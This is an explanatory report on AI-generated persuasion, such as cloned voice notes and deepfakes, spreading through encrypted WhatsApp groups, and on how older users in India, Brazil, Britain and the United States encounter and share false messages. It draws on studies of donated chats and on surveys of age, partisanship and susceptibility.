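# Countering AI-generated persuasion on end-to-end encrypted messaging among older users

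## Encrypted group chats, forwarding and AI-generated persuasion

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the phones of the people in the chat can unscramble it, which prevents the company carrying the message from reading it. WhatsApp, which is owned by Meta, protects personal chats this way and says it has three billion users.

AI-generated persuasion is text, audio, images or video that someone makes with AI to change what people believe or do. The aim may be political, medical or fraudulent. On a public platform such as Facebook, the company can search for, label or remove such material, and researchers can measure how far it spread. Nobody outside an encrypted chat can do any of that. As Hall, Lawson and colleagues note in *Beyond Quick Fixes*, a study based on interviews with British users, messaging services also have no public archive, which is partly why so little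 is known about their role in spreading false claims.

AI-generated persuasion in encrypted chats matters particularly for older people, because messaging is often their main online activity. Many also started using the internet only recently. In Brazil, fewer than half of people aged 60 and over used it in 2019, and about three quarters do now.

### One voice note, two groups

Suppose that a forty-second recording is going round in which a famous heart specialist tells patients to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets. The specialist never said it. Someone made the recording with a voice clone, meaning synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, and put it on a video site. A man saves the audio and sends it to his family's WhatsApp group. His aunt, who is 70, listens to it there and forwards it to a group of her former colleagues. (The case is invented, but the mechanics are WhatsApp's.)

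The man's phone scrambles each message before sending it. According to WhatsApp's help page *About end-to-end encryption*, only the sender and the recipients hold the keys, the keys change with every message, and voice messages get the same protection as text. The company finished introducing the system in 2016, and according to its announcement, WhatsApp's *end-to-end encryption*, group chats had it by default too. In a group, the sender's phone first gives every other member's phone a key for reading his messages. It can then scramble each message once, and WhatsApp's servers pass the same unreadable copy to everyone.

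So the servers cannot play the file, but they do handle metadata, meaning facts about a message other than its content, such as who sent it, to whom and when. WhatsApp says it knows which phone numbers belong to which group, along with the group's name, description and picture, and that it uses these to ban groups it suspects of abuse. It estimates a user's country or city from the phone number and internet address. It says it keeps no log of who everyone is messaging, but that it can see who is messaging whom once it has identified a problem such as spam, and that it sometimes receives legal orders for this information. These are the company's own statements, and outsiders cannot easily check what it stores. If they are accurate, WhatsApp can know that this family has a group and who is in it, but not that the message concerned blood pressure or that the voice was synthetic.

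The aunt's phone decrypts the voice note and keeps a readable copy. Her screen shows her nephew's name, the time and a play button, but not the video site or the account that posted the clip. That information was lost before encryption, when the nephew saved only the audio and sent it as his own message.

When a woman forwards a fake medical note from her family group to a group of former colleagues, her phone makes a new message from the copy it already holds, encrypts it for the second group and sends it under her name. The app adds a small "forwarded" tag, but not the name of the nephew who sent her the note, the name of the family group or the date he sent it. Her former colleagues therefore receive medical advice from someone they have known for years. Leaving out these details protects people who say things in a family chat that they would not want strangers to see with their name attached,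 but it also protects whoever made the fake. Some governments have asked for "traceability", a way of finding whoever first sent a message, which WhatsApp lists among the "bad ideas" it has resisted.

WhatsApp gives recipients another clue by labelling a message "forwarded many times" once people have passed it on at least five times. It also restricts how widely users can send such messages on.

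Both groups in this story are private, meaning that people can join only when a member adds or invites them. Anyone can join a public group through a posted link. Encryption works the same way in both kinds of group, but a researcher who follows the link to a public group can read everything members post from then on. For that reason, most of what scholars have measured on WhatsApp comes from public groups, so it is hard to draw conclusions about families from these data. Private groups are not necessarily intimate, either. *WhatsApp in the World* (eds. Udupa and Wasserman, 2025) describes how political organisers use seemingly closed groups to broadcast messages from the top down.

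### What AI adds

Rumours about tablets spread in family chats long before voice cloning existed. Synthetic media, meaning audio, images or video created or altered with AI, makes convincing rumours easier to produce.

A voice-cloning program builds a numerical description of a person's voice from a sample of their speech, then reads any typed sentence in that voice. Current tools need between a few seconds and a few minutes of speech, which a broadcast interview with a heart specialist or a wedding video of a grandson can provide. Flaws in the imitation are harder to notice in a voice note because there is no face to examine, people play it through a small speaker, and listeners don't expect studio sound.

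Video takes more work to fake, though less than it used to. A forger can generate a whole scene from a written description, or alter only the mouth in genuine footage to match new audio. The second method keeps the rest of the footage real, such as the hospital and the doctor's white coat.

Language models write fluent text in most widely written languages, which removes the clumsy grammar that people have learned to treat as a warning sign. They also make it easy to produce several hundred versions of one message, each with a different town, hospital or dosage. A fact-checker who has already dealt with one version then has to recognise the next as the same claim. WhatsApp's forwarding tag depends on how often people have passed on a given message, so a new version starts with no forwarding history, even if the claim is old.

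Even with AI, someone still has to get a recording into a first group, and its spread then depends on people forwarding it. Older people mostly receive AI-generated content rather than make it. In *TIC Domicílios 2025* (2025), a household survey by the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br, 6% of internet users aged 60 and over had used generative AI, compared with 32% of all internet users. Cetic.br did not ask whether using these tools makes people better at spotting what they produce.

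### Mistakes, persuasion and fraud

The word "misinformation" covers the aunt, the person who made the recording and a thief, and it is worth pulling them apart.

The aunt mistakenly passed the note on because she was worried about her friends. People who recognise a claim as misleading may also share it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in its *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025) that 13% of people who had come across a misleading story shared it on their social media profile to let others know about it, and warned that this may spread the story further. That figure concerns public profiles, and a family chat may work differently. Somebody in the aunt's position does not mean to deceive anyone, so a warning or correction that reaches her in time has a fair chance of changing what she does.

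Whoever made the recording was trying to persuade people, perhaps to sell a herbal alternative, campaign against drug companies, or damage a health minister before an election. Telling the maker that the claim is false achieves nothing, because he already knows. Persuasion also does not require a false claim. A candidate's team can use a clone of her voice to present her real policies in a language she does not speak, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

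Fraudsters want money or passwords, and they often don't need messages to be forwarded. A scammer who uses AI to impersonate a grandson and ask his grandmother for an urgent transfer needs only a one-to-one chat. The message carries no "forwarded" label, and no other relatives are in the chat to object. Limits on forwarding therefore do little against this sort of scam. Detectors that listen for scams on the phone are also little help when a relative forwards misleading messages she sincerely believes.

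The same file can fall into all of these categories as it is forwarded. If the herbal remedy does not exist, the seller commits fraud by sending the recording, but the person who later forwards it to the retired colleagues is making an honest mistake.

### How many older people use messaging

Official figures by age mostly count messaging in general, so they are only a proxy for encrypted messaging. Surveys also use different age cutoffs for "older".

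In the United Kingdom, 90% of online adults use WhatsApp, according to Ofcom's 2025 figure as reported in NDTV's *YouTube Leads UK Online Viewing With 51 Minutes Daily*. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) places it among the three apps that adults use most. Neither figure is broken down by age. People aged 65 and over spend less time online than the average adult, at 3 hours 20 minutes a day against four and a half hours, according to Ofcom's *Online Nation 2025* (2025). ISPreview reported Ofcom's 2026 findings that 68% of internet users aged 75 and over use social media, a category that includes messaging apps, and that 76% of social media users of all ages message or call on them. If that 76% holds for people aged 75 and over, roughly half of those who are online use such apps to message or call.

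Brazil has the most detailed numbers, but its surveys differ on how many older people are online. Cetic.br interviewed 24,535 people face to face between March and August 2025 and counted 54% of those aged 60 and over as internet users. Its *Usuários de Internet, por atividades realizadas na Internet* (2025) reports that 83% of these users had sent instant messages, which is about 45% of all Brazilians of that age. *Acesso à Internet e à televisão e posse de telefone móvel celular*, from the national statistics office, IBGE, reports that 74.5% of people aged 60 and over had used the internet in the three months before an interview in late 2025, up from 44.9% in 2019. If 83% of that larger group also sent messages, the share of all Brazilians aged 60 and over who message would be about 62%.

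The second survey's later date can hardly explain a gap of twenty points, which probably has more to do with definitions. Cetic.br also publishes a wider count that includes people who use the internet on a phone or use an app that needs a connection, and this adds about six million Brazilians of all ages. Some of them evidently send messages every day without thinking of it as "using the internet", so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth for WhatsApp.

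In Cetic.br's table, 97% of Brazilian internet users aged 25 to 34 send instant messages and 94% use social networks. Among those aged 60 and over, the figures are 83% and 57%. This difference matters for almost all research about age and false claims, because a study of public social networks would miss many of the older people whom a voice note can reach.

In India, by contrast, the charity HelpAge India (2025) surveyed more than 5,700 young people and people over 60 in ten cities and found that 41% of the older group owned a smartphone and only 13% used the internet or social media, as the newspaper Deccan Herald reported in *88% seniors offline, HelpAge urges action*. Two thirds of the older group found digital tools too confusing, and about half avoided them for fear of making an error, according to Outlook Money's *Digital Divide Among Elderly*. As in Brazil, some smartphone owners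 may use WhatsApp without calling it the internet, so the 13% figure could be too low for messaging. But the sample was urban, and smartphones are probably scarcer among older people in villages. HelpAge also found that 88% of communication between the generations is face to face, Deccan Herald reported. An older person with a basic phone can still hear a cloned voice when a grandchild plays it aloud, and no phone will record that she heard it.

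The United States is an exception because WhatsApp is still a minority service there. Gottfried and Park (2025) found in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* that 32% of adults use it, up from 23% in 2021, although the Pew Research Center changed its survey method in between. By contrast, 45% of Americans aged 65 and over use Facebook every day. These usage patterns probably help explain why American research on older people and false news has so often relied on public platforms.

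### What leaves the phone

The company that runs an encrypted messaging service cannot read the messages, so protections for older users have to work without that access. Proposals do this in different ways, and how much privacy users lose depends on what leaves the phone, who receives it, and whether the user chose to send it.

WhatsApp's existing features differ in how much of a chat they share with the company. If one of the former colleagues reports the voice note, the company receives it in readable form, because she has a readable copy and has chosen to share it. ProPublica's investigation *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* found more than 1,000 contract workers in Austin, Dublin and Singapore reviewing messages that users had flagged, usually spending less than a minute on each. If a group member asks Meta AI, the company's chatbot, a question,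 Meta receives only what members send to the bot, according to WhatsApp.

Other routes involve less choice and expose messages after delivery, when encryption in transit no longer protects them. The Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp Privacy Review* points out that if a contact backs up chats without end-to-end encryption, your messages to that person are exposed too. Police can also take the phone itself. Udupa and Wasserman describe states that seize suspected dissenters' devices and download what is on them.

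Client-side detection checks a message on the user's own phone, before encryption or after decryption. Its effect on privacy depends on whether it reports what it finds. Software that only warns the user sends nothing off the phone. If the same software also notifies the company or the police, it discloses information about a private message that the user never agreed to share. WhatsApp describes "client-side scanning" as one of the bad ideas it has fought.

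The last part of the question, about choice, is harder in a group than between two people. A colleague who reports the voice note has chosen to send it, and few would object, since the recording came from a stranger. But if the nephew had added a few words about his own blood pressure and tablets, she could report those too. He would have no say, and under the app's ordinary rules he would never find out.

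## How false messages spread: five million messages from villages in Uttar Pradesh

When someone reports a voice note to WhatsApp, the company receives a private message it could not otherwise read. Researchers get access to encrypted chats in much the same way, by asking members to share messages from their own chats. Users who agree provide what researchers call donated data, and software removes personal details from it.

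In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) examined whether harmful messages, including false ones, travel further than ordinary ones. Between October 2023 and June 2024, 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India, donated 5,158,879 messages from 5,953 groups. Most earlier work had covered public groups, so these data gave a rare view of how messages move between private ones.

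### Who donated, and what

The team picked ten districts at random and then ten villages in each, with an average of about 35 donors per village. They took each village's mix of ages, castes and religions from the census, and surveyors recruited people until they had filled a quota for each category. Quotas stop a sample from filling up with, say, young people of one caste, but they do not make it random. Surveyors take whoever agrees, and people who let a stranger copy their chats may differ from those who refuse. The team set no quota for gender. If women in these villages mostly use family groups and men belong to more political ones, a sample with too few women would make political messages look more common than they are.

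Donors chose which groups to share, and most shared almost 90% of them. The software copied messages from the two months before and the two months after the donation, and the team removed phone numbers and email addresses and blurred faces before storing anything. The study excluded groups with five members or fewer, which leaves out the smallest family groups. It also has no one-to-one chats, where a scammer posing as a grandson would write. The included groups had a median of 104 members, and many revolved around politics, religion, caste or region. Although a member has to let new people in, groups like these are more public than a family conversation.

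When one person donates a group of 104, the researchers also receive what the other 103 wrote, and those people may never have agreed to it. Removing names makes the messages harder to trace, and university ethics boards approved the procedure. But the problem is the same as with the nephew's remarks about his blood pressure, except that a university receives the messages instead of WhatsApp.

### Following a message from group to group

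To track how a message spread, the team had to recognise it each time it appeared. For images and video they used perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when someone crops or recompresses a file. A similar technique gives matching codes to texts with nearly the same wording. Both methods work well for copies but less well when a language model has rewritten a claim, because a thoroughly reworded text may count as a new message. A claim can therefore reach more people than any single version of it.

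For each message, matching produced a list of the groups where it appeared and the time it first arrived in each. The list does not include who passed it to whom, so Liu and colleagues had to infer that. They assumed that each group received the message from exactly one other group, and that a short delay makes a link more likely than a long one. The chance that group *u* passed a message to group *v* is proportional to e^(−Δ/α), where Δ is the time between the two arrivals and α sets how quickly the chance fades. If a video reaches group A on Monday, group B at nine on Tuesday and group C an hour later, B is a more likely source for C than A is. A program considers all the messages together and looks for the network of links that makes the observed arrival times most probable, so two groups that keep receiving the same messages in the same order end up connected.

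The result is only a fragment of the full spread, because most groups in Uttar Pradesh had no donor in them. To estimate the whole, the researchers modeled it as a regular tree in which every group passes the message to *b* others (the breadth) for *h* rounds (the depth). With a breadth of 2 and a depth of 2, one group passes the message to two, and those two pass it to four, so seven groups see it. The researchers assumed that each group had the same chance of being in the sample, calculated what the fragment should look like for different values of *b* and *h*, and chose the values that best matched the actual fragment.

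The researchers assumed that any given group had a 2% chance of being in the sample, because surveyors had reached about 1% of each village and donors' groups overlap. If the true chance was 2%, both ends of any one link would be in the sample only once in 2,500 times, and even a message that passed through 800 groups would usually leave no direct link to observe. Most of the links that the program draws must therefore skip over unsampled groups, and the estimates depend heavily on the assumption that messages spread in a regular tree.

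Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated messages whose true paths they knew. Its depth estimates were within about 3% of the truth for messages that travelled about ten rounds, but 17 to 25% too high for those that travelled about six. The real WhatsApp messages had an estimated depth of between four and five rounds, shallower than any in the simulation, so this is probably the least reliable number in the study. The simulation also used the same kind of fading delay that the method assumes, which made the test easier for the method.

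A more reassuring check uses WhatsApp's count of how many times each message had been forwarded, which the researchers had left out of the estimation. Estimated breadth was 2.79 for messages with no forwarding history and 3.38 for those forwarded at least five times, an order that would be unlikely if the estimates were meaningless.

### What travelled furthest

Of the messages with a forwarding count, about three quarters had never been forwarded, and about 1.5% carried the "forwarded many times" label. A professional fact-checker reviewed all 2,019 items with that label from October to December 2023 and classed 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech, 116 as political propaganda and 1,149 as normal, which covered greetings, advertisements, religious content and news. Liu and colleagues do not account for the other 242. Misinformation made up about 20% of all the items, or about 23% if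 those 242 are excluded.

The last column below is calculated from the study's averages by raising the breadth to the power of the depth, which gives the number of groups in the final round of the tree.

| Type of message | Breadth | Depth | Groups in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | about 730 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | about 670 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | about 560 |
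| Normal, forwarded many times | 3.47 | 4.77 | about 380 |
| Everything unlabelled | 2.85 | 4.50 | about 110 |

Small differences in breadth and depth compound with every round of forwarding. Using the actual sizes of the groups, Liu and colleagues estimated that harmful messages (all three kinds together) reach about five times as many people as normal ones, and nearly twice as many as normal ones that had also been forwarded many times. Propaganda, which need not be false, spread furthest of the three, and misinformation spread least far.

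Video made up about 87% of both the hate speech and the propaganda, while the misinformation was split more evenly between images and video. But format explains little of the difference in spread. With forwarding count and type of content held constant, video added about 0.04 to a message's breadth, while being misinformation added about 0.33.

Video looks more important in another collection from the same state. In a 2026 conference paper, *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, Nemani and Garimella analysed messages that 3,127 people donated from April to September 2024, around India's general election. They had AI models sort the messages by topic, then checked how many carried the "forwarded many times" label. The label appeared on 0.75% of texts and 8.9% of videos about health, and on 1.1% of texts and 10.3% of videos about politics. This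 is compatible with the earlier result, because videos may be much more likely to take off without going much further than other messages that do. For anyone worried about a fake heart specialist, the likelihood of taking off probably matters more.

Neither paper has figures for voice notes. Liu and colleagues divide their messages into text, images and video, as do Nemani and Garimella. The forty-second recording about blood-pressure tablets would appear in these studies only if someone had put it in a video.

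### One fact-checker, and only viral messages

Harmful messages reached more people than normal messages that had also spread widely, but less than twice as many. The claim that they reach five times as many people is weaker because it compares them with all other messages, most of which nobody had forwarded. The fact-checker labelled only items that people had already forwarded many times, so the comparison with widely spread normal messages is much fairer.

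Even this fairer comparison does not settle whether false messages in general spread further than true ones. A false rumour that never spread beyond its first group was not labelled, so it is counted among the unlabelled messages. The study would have produced the same numbers even if most false rumours stopped there and a few spread very far.

The labels depend on one person's judgment, and a different fact-checker could well have produced a number noticeably different from 401. Nemani and Garimella recruited 40 people from the places where they had collected the chats and had at least three of them judge each of 16,379 messages. Agreement mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The annotators sometimes treated messages as ordinary that the researchers considered plainly false or hateful.

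Familiarity could also have biased the result, because professional fact-checkers are more likely to recognise false claims that have already circulated widely, the kind they get asked about. Obscure falsehoods would then have been labelled "normal", making misinformation appear to spread further than it does. Liu and colleagues do not test for this, and adding a second fact-checker with the same habits would not remove the problem.

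Their checks on the sampling rate are more convincing. They repeated the analysis with rates from 1% to 5%, and misinformation spread more widely than normal viral messages each time. By the same arithmetic, their averages imply that a misinformation message reaches about 1,200 groups in its final round at a rate of 1% and about 210 at 5%, both one and a half times the figure for normal viral messages. The true rate may be lower than 1%, because a message forwarded many times passes through villages that no surveyor visited. The ratio is therefore somewhat reliable, but the estimated numbers of groups are much less so.

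The study has almost nothing on older users. It found no significant difference in how messages spread by the age of the donor who first introduced them, but its oldest age band was "over 35", which groups 36-year-olds with 80-year-olds. Other data are needed to determine who does the sharing.

### Public groups, and private groups in three countries

In public political groups before India's 2019 election, between 10% and 13% of images carried misinformation, depending on how the researchers sampled them. The 20% from Uttar Pradesh doesn't show that private groups are worse, because it is a share of items that had already spread widely, while the 2019 figure is a share of images whether or not they spread. Nobody knows what share of everything in the Uttar Pradesh chats was false, but it could be much smaller than 20%, since only about one message in seventy had gone viral.

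*Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison. The study used the same donation tool and "forwarded many times" label in three countries, though with far fewer people.

| Where and when | Donors | Items forwarded many times | Labelled misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh, October–December 2023 | 3,500 villagers (over the whole study) | 2,019 | 20–23% |
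| A village in Jharkhand, India, June–August 2023 | 31 men aged 21–34 | 604 | over 25% |
| Indonesia, March–July 2024 | 74 students aged 18–24 | 177 | about 30% |
| Colombia, February–August 2024 | 75 people aged 18–64 | 610 | about 10% |

The threefold gap between Indonesia and Colombia may have as much to do with the annotators and donors as with the countries. The Indonesian annotator was a student who relied on a government list of hoaxes, while in Colombia a local professional worked with the head of a fact-checking unit. The Colombian donors were also probably better educated and further to the left than most Colombians. None of the donors in Jharkhand or Indonesia was older than 34. Only the Colombian sample could have included people in their sixties, and it had no one over 64.

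The patterns common to the samples are more useful than the percentages. Family, friendship and neighbourhood groups were the most common kind, but political and activist groups supplied a large part of the viral messages. Claims kept reappearing after fact-checkers had debunked them. Across all three countries, Garimella and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which a member challenged a false claim. Members who stayed silent did not necessarily believe the claims, since people may keep quiet to avoid a quarrel or correct a relative by phone.

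### How much of it came from AI

The first count, now outdated, is from 2023. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined more than 2,000 items donated by about 400 villagers in India, all forwarded many times between August and October of that year. He found fewer than a dozen made with AI, nearly all images or videos. Some were deceptive, such as pictures of a futuristic railway station presented as a real one in the city of Ayodhya. In one video, a muscular Hindu monk made hateful remarks about Muslims, with software matching his lips to the words. Garimella found no AI-written text, but he pointed out that it is hard to distinguish from human writing, so finding none does not show that there was none.

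During voting in the 2024 general election, Garimella told reporters that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated, according to Interaksyon's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Fact-checkers in the same report said most false pictures and videos came from simpler methods, such as editing real footage or giving it a false caption.

Two years later, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) published the full measurement in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*. They analysed 2.1 million images collected from about 6,500 groups in Uttar Pradesh between March and July 2024. From a random tenth of the images, one AI model flagged those that might be AI-made, a second model checked them, and human experts reviewed the 3,158 that remained. This process confirmed 0.7% of the sample as AI-made. After allowing for images the first model had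 missed, they estimated the share at about 1.1%, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 1.8%.

Of the AI images Chauchard and Garimella found, 67% were greetings, devotional pictures and similar pleasantries, 23% were art or entertainment, and only 3.7% were explicitly political. On those proportions, the whole collection of 2.1 million images would have contained roughly 850 political AI images. AI images were also less likely than others to be labelled "forwarded many times". Chauchard and Garimella think viewers distrusted the glossy look, and that campaigners saw little reason to pay for AI when a mislabelled photograph was cheaper and more persuasive.

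The 1.1% seems reliable as a rough total for images in one state in mid-2024. The finding that these images were mostly harmless is less certain. The first model detected 98% of test images from one popular generator but only 49% from a more photorealistic one. Anyone making a picture to fool people has good reason to use the photorealistic kind, so the missed images probably include a larger share of serious fakes than the ones the researchers found. Adjusting the total for missed images does not show what was in them. The measurement did not cover video or audio.

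The experts also rejected many of the suspected images. If 0.7% refers to the whole sample of about 210,000 images, they confirmed around 1,500 of 3,158, so about half of the images left after screening by two AI models were false alarms. Nemani and Garimella did not count AI-made content in the election messages they studied.

AI-generated images may already have been more common on public platforms at the time. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites an estimate that about 12% of the images in ordinary users' posts on X about the 2024 American presidential election were AI-generated. That is roughly ten times the share in Uttar Pradesh, but the X figure covers only election posts, while the Uttar Pradesh figure also includes images such as good-morning pictures and shop advertisements.

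No one seems to have published a count of AI-made messages in private chats for 2025 or 2026. Image, video and voice generators have become much better and easier to use since mid-2024, which weakens the reasons Chauchard and Garimella gave for their low figure. Their 1% is probably too low for today, but any estimate of how much would be a guess. The closest recent figure comes from Brazil's 2026 election campaign, in Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). A monitoring project called VigIA analysed 920 AI-made items and classed 554 of them (60%) as deepfakes, and most of the posts lacked the label that Brazil's election rules require. Greetings and devotional pictures dominated the Indian collection. Part of the difference must come from how each team gathered its material, since a project that monitors an election has little reason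 to collect greetings.

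## Who shares false messages: age and partisanship in the United States and Brazil

The donated chats that Liu and colleagues studied cannot show whether people in their sixties and seventies forward more messages than others do. Most research on age and false messages uses data from public social networks in the United States, and its best-known result is ten years old.

During the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook users over 65 shared almost seven times as much fake news as adults under 30 and more than twice as much as the next-oldest group, according to CU Boulder's article *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why*. Gender, income and education had no consistent relationship with sharing. On Twitter, people over 50 did 80% of the fake news sharing.

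Those ratios are large partly because the numbers behind them are small. Ben Lyons, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, agrees that a greater proportion of older people share misinformation but notes that the total is still low (Harvard Gazette, 2026). The 2016 researchers also could not separate the effects of age from those of generation (Euronews, 2019). People over 65 might share more because of changes that come with age, or because they came late to the internet. If coming late to the internet explains it, the gap should close as people who grew up online grow old.

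### Judging headlines in two elections

Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, tested two explanations for the gap. Older people might be worse at telling true from false, or they might be more willing to share whatever suits their own party. The paper, published online in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* in November 2025, reports two studies of people aged 18 to 80. Both took place in 2022, one around Brazil's presidential election with 697 participants and the other around the American midterms with 1,716.

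Each participant saw headlines about politics in their own country, some favorable to the right and some to the left. Fact-checkers had found some of them false, but participants did not know which. In one false American headline, Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and in a false Brazilian one, President Jair Bolsonaro planned to cut civil servants' salaries by a quarter. Participants rated how likely they would be to share each story on social media. In a follow-up experiment, they also judged whether each story was true.

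Ramos and Van Boven analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell true headlines from false ones separately from how readily they accept headlines in general. In its standard form, *H* is the share of true headlines a person accepts and *F* is the share of false headlines they accept. Discernment is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The person's threshold is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], and a lower threshold means they accept headlines more readily. Partisan bias is a lower threshold for headlines that favour one's own side than for those that favour the other.

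Two invented readers show why the distinction matters. Each sees forty headlines, ten of every kind.

| Headlines accepted, out of ten | Even-handed reader | Partisan reader |
|---|---|---|
| True, flatters own side | 7 | 9 |
| False, flatters own side | 3 | 6 |
| True, flatters other side | 7 | 4 |
| False, flatters other side | 3 | 1 |

Both readers have a discernment of about 1.0 for headlines from either side. The even-handed reader's threshold is always zero, while the partisan reader's is −0.77 for friendly headlines and +0.77 for hostile ones. Over the whole set, the even-handed reader accepts six false headlines and the partisan reader accepts seven. But in a chat group that shares only friendly headlines, the partisan reader accepts twice as many false ones as the even-handed reader.

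Age predicted partisan bias in both what participants believed and what they would share, even after Ramos and Van Boven controlled for income and education, but it did not robustly predict discernment in either. According to CU Boulder, people aged 55 and over were significantly more likely than younger people to share political misinformation, and the partisan bias grew stronger with age. The pattern held across political parties and in both countries, although Brazil has about thirty parties and the United States has two major ones.

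The researchers also measured whether people stop to check a tempting first answer, whether they enjoy thinking hard, and how much they trust their gut. If older people shared along party lines because they thought less carefully, these measures should have explained at least part of the age effect, but they did not.

Ramos and Van Boven call both studies exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated with the prediction fixed beforehand. Participants also said what they would share but did not actually share anything. The question was about social media, where a post may reach employers and old schoolfriends, and people might send a relative a story in a private message that they would never post on Facebook.

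It is also unclear what the bias consists of. Van Boven describes older adults as behaving in a "knee-jerk partisan fashion" when a story flatters their candidate. Lyons, in the Harvard Gazette, thinks that older people save effort by relying on what they already know, and that their political knowledge leans towards their own party. On that account, they are honestly judging what sounds plausible. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from headline ratings alone. Appeals to be less partisan might help with knee-jerk reactions, but readers relying on one-sided knowledge probably need better information.

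### How large the bias is

The abstract of Ramos and Van Boven's paper gives the direction of the age effect but not its size. The best figures come from *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news* (Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler, 2024), an American study with a similar result. It used three YouGov surveys from 2018, in which 9,944 people rated the accuracy of headlines on a scale from 1 to 4. About half of them also let the researchers record which websites they visited, so for them the study has data on both judgments and behaviour.

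Holding education, political interest and several other traits constant, people aged 60 and over were more sceptical than 18-to-29-year-olds of both false and mainstream headlines, rating each kind 0.16 points lower. The two age groups therefore did not differ in discernment.

Party made a bigger difference. The youngest group rated a false headline 0.48 points higher when it suited their party, and the oldest group rated it 0.63 points higher. For mainstream headlines, the figures were 0.36 and 0.64. These gaps are moderate on a scale that spans three points, and young people were clearly partisan too.

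The same figures imply that the older group's extra bias on false stories came mostly from rejecting the other side's stories. Older people rated unfriendly false headlines 0.22 points lower than young people did, but friendly ones only 0.07 lower. When respondents rated headlines again a few weeks later, the older group rated the friendly false ones about 0.07 higher. Overall, older people were no more inclined than the young to believe false headlines, so "gullible" is a poor description of them.

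People aged 60 and over were five percentage points more likely than the youngest group to visit at least one dubious news site. Such visits were uncommon at any age. Only 6 to 10% of respondents made one, though a few people made many, and one made 438.

Lyons and colleagues think hyperpartisan news, meaning heavily slanted stories that fact-checkers have not found false, explains part of this puzzle. Older people did not mark these stories down as they did the other two kinds, and they were 0.17 points worse than the youngest group at telling them from mainstream news. Researchers often count "fake news" online using lists of disreputable websites, which publish many slanted stories as well as invented ones. Some of the age gap in sharing on public platforms may therefore come from slanted news rather than false news.

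The supply of false news also affects who shares it. Academic conference notes on snurb.info, a scholar's blog, attribute the American link between age and dubious content to older Republicans, because most such content leans right. That is compatible with Ramos and Van Boven's finding that bias rises with age across parties, because two groups with the same bias will share different amounts of false news if one receives more of it. Surveys don't measure this effect because they show everyone the same number of headlines from each side. AI could change the balance of supply, since a language model can write for either side at almost no cost.

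### Memory and digital skill

The evidence for general mental decline in older people is weak, though before these studies it was a usual explanation for why they share false messages, along with not understanding the internet. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found older adults better than younger ones at telling true news from false. Experience seems to help. Repeating that the leopard is the fastest land animal is likely to fool young adults but not older ones, according to the 2020 Los Angeles Times op-ed *Older people spread more fake news, a deadly habit in the COVID-19 pandemic*. These results come from people who were well enough to take part in research, so they probably leave out most people with dementia.

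Memory may still play a part, through repetition. People tend to rate a claim as more accurate when they have seen it before. Lyons (2023), in *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*, tested whether this effect changes with age by re-analysing 139,082 headline ratings from 8,730 Americans surveyed twice. The effect was strongest in people aged 60 and over, and especially for false news. This may be the most relevant finding for WhatsApp, where debunked claims keep coming back. An older woman in five groups could come across the fake heart specialist five times in a week. However, Lyons's respondents read headlines, and nobody seems to have tested repeated voice notes.

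Lack of digital skill is harder to rule out as an explanation. CU Boulder cites studies in which older people more often confused where information came from and failed to tell paid advertisements from news. Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler reasoned that if poor skill caused the problem, training should help older people most. In one of their surveys, a randomly chosen half of respondents read ten tips for spotting false news. The tips lowered belief in false headlines by about 0.2 points overall, but worked no better for people aged 60 and over than for the youngest group. This result counts against the skill explanation but does not refute it, because the surveys did not measure digital skill, and ten tips about web addresses and page layout may be too little to make up for a lack of it.

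Research on WhatsApp also suggests that ignorance is not the main reason people share false messages. People who know the app well can forward more, and researchers writing for the London School of Economics found that Indian users who passed on misinformation and hate speech often had up-to-date digital skills. Prejudice against Muslims and Dalits explained the sharing better than illiteracy did. HuffPost India reported that technologically literate Hindu men, both young and middle-aged, were more likely to share such material.

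Skill in judging sources is also less useful in a chat than on the web. A forwarded message seldom shows where it came from, so even a 25-year-old with that skill may have no source to judge.

### Health advice, care and greetings

Party loyalty can explain why someone forwards a story about a candidate, but it is a much less obvious reason for an older person to forward advice about blood-pressure tablets.

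*Exposure to low-credibility online health content* (Lyons, King and colleagues, 2026) linked a survey of 1,059 Americans to records of their browsing on websites and YouTube. Few people came across dubious health sites during the four weeks of tracking, according to the University of Utah. Older adults, particularly those who lean right, made a disproportionate share of the visits. People aged 60 and over were significantly more likely to visit such sites than those aged 18 to 29, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The older you get, the more likely you are to embrace health misinformation* (2026).

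The study found that people see little dubious health content overall, but this does not show that the age gap is smaller for health than for politics. In *Misinformation and the Aging American*, Lyons (2026) describes older Americans as disproportionately consuming and sharing low-credibility material on both subjects. Health can also be a partisan issue. *Agreement with COVID-19 disinformation among Portuguese-speaking older adults* found that older Brazilians agreed with false claims about the virus more than older people in other countries did, and suggested that Brazil's politicised response to the pandemic played a part.

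Evidence on age and Covid-19 misinformation is mixed. *One Dose Is Not Enough* cites research in which older age was only weakly associated with susceptibility to such misinformation in four of five countries, the exception being Mexico.

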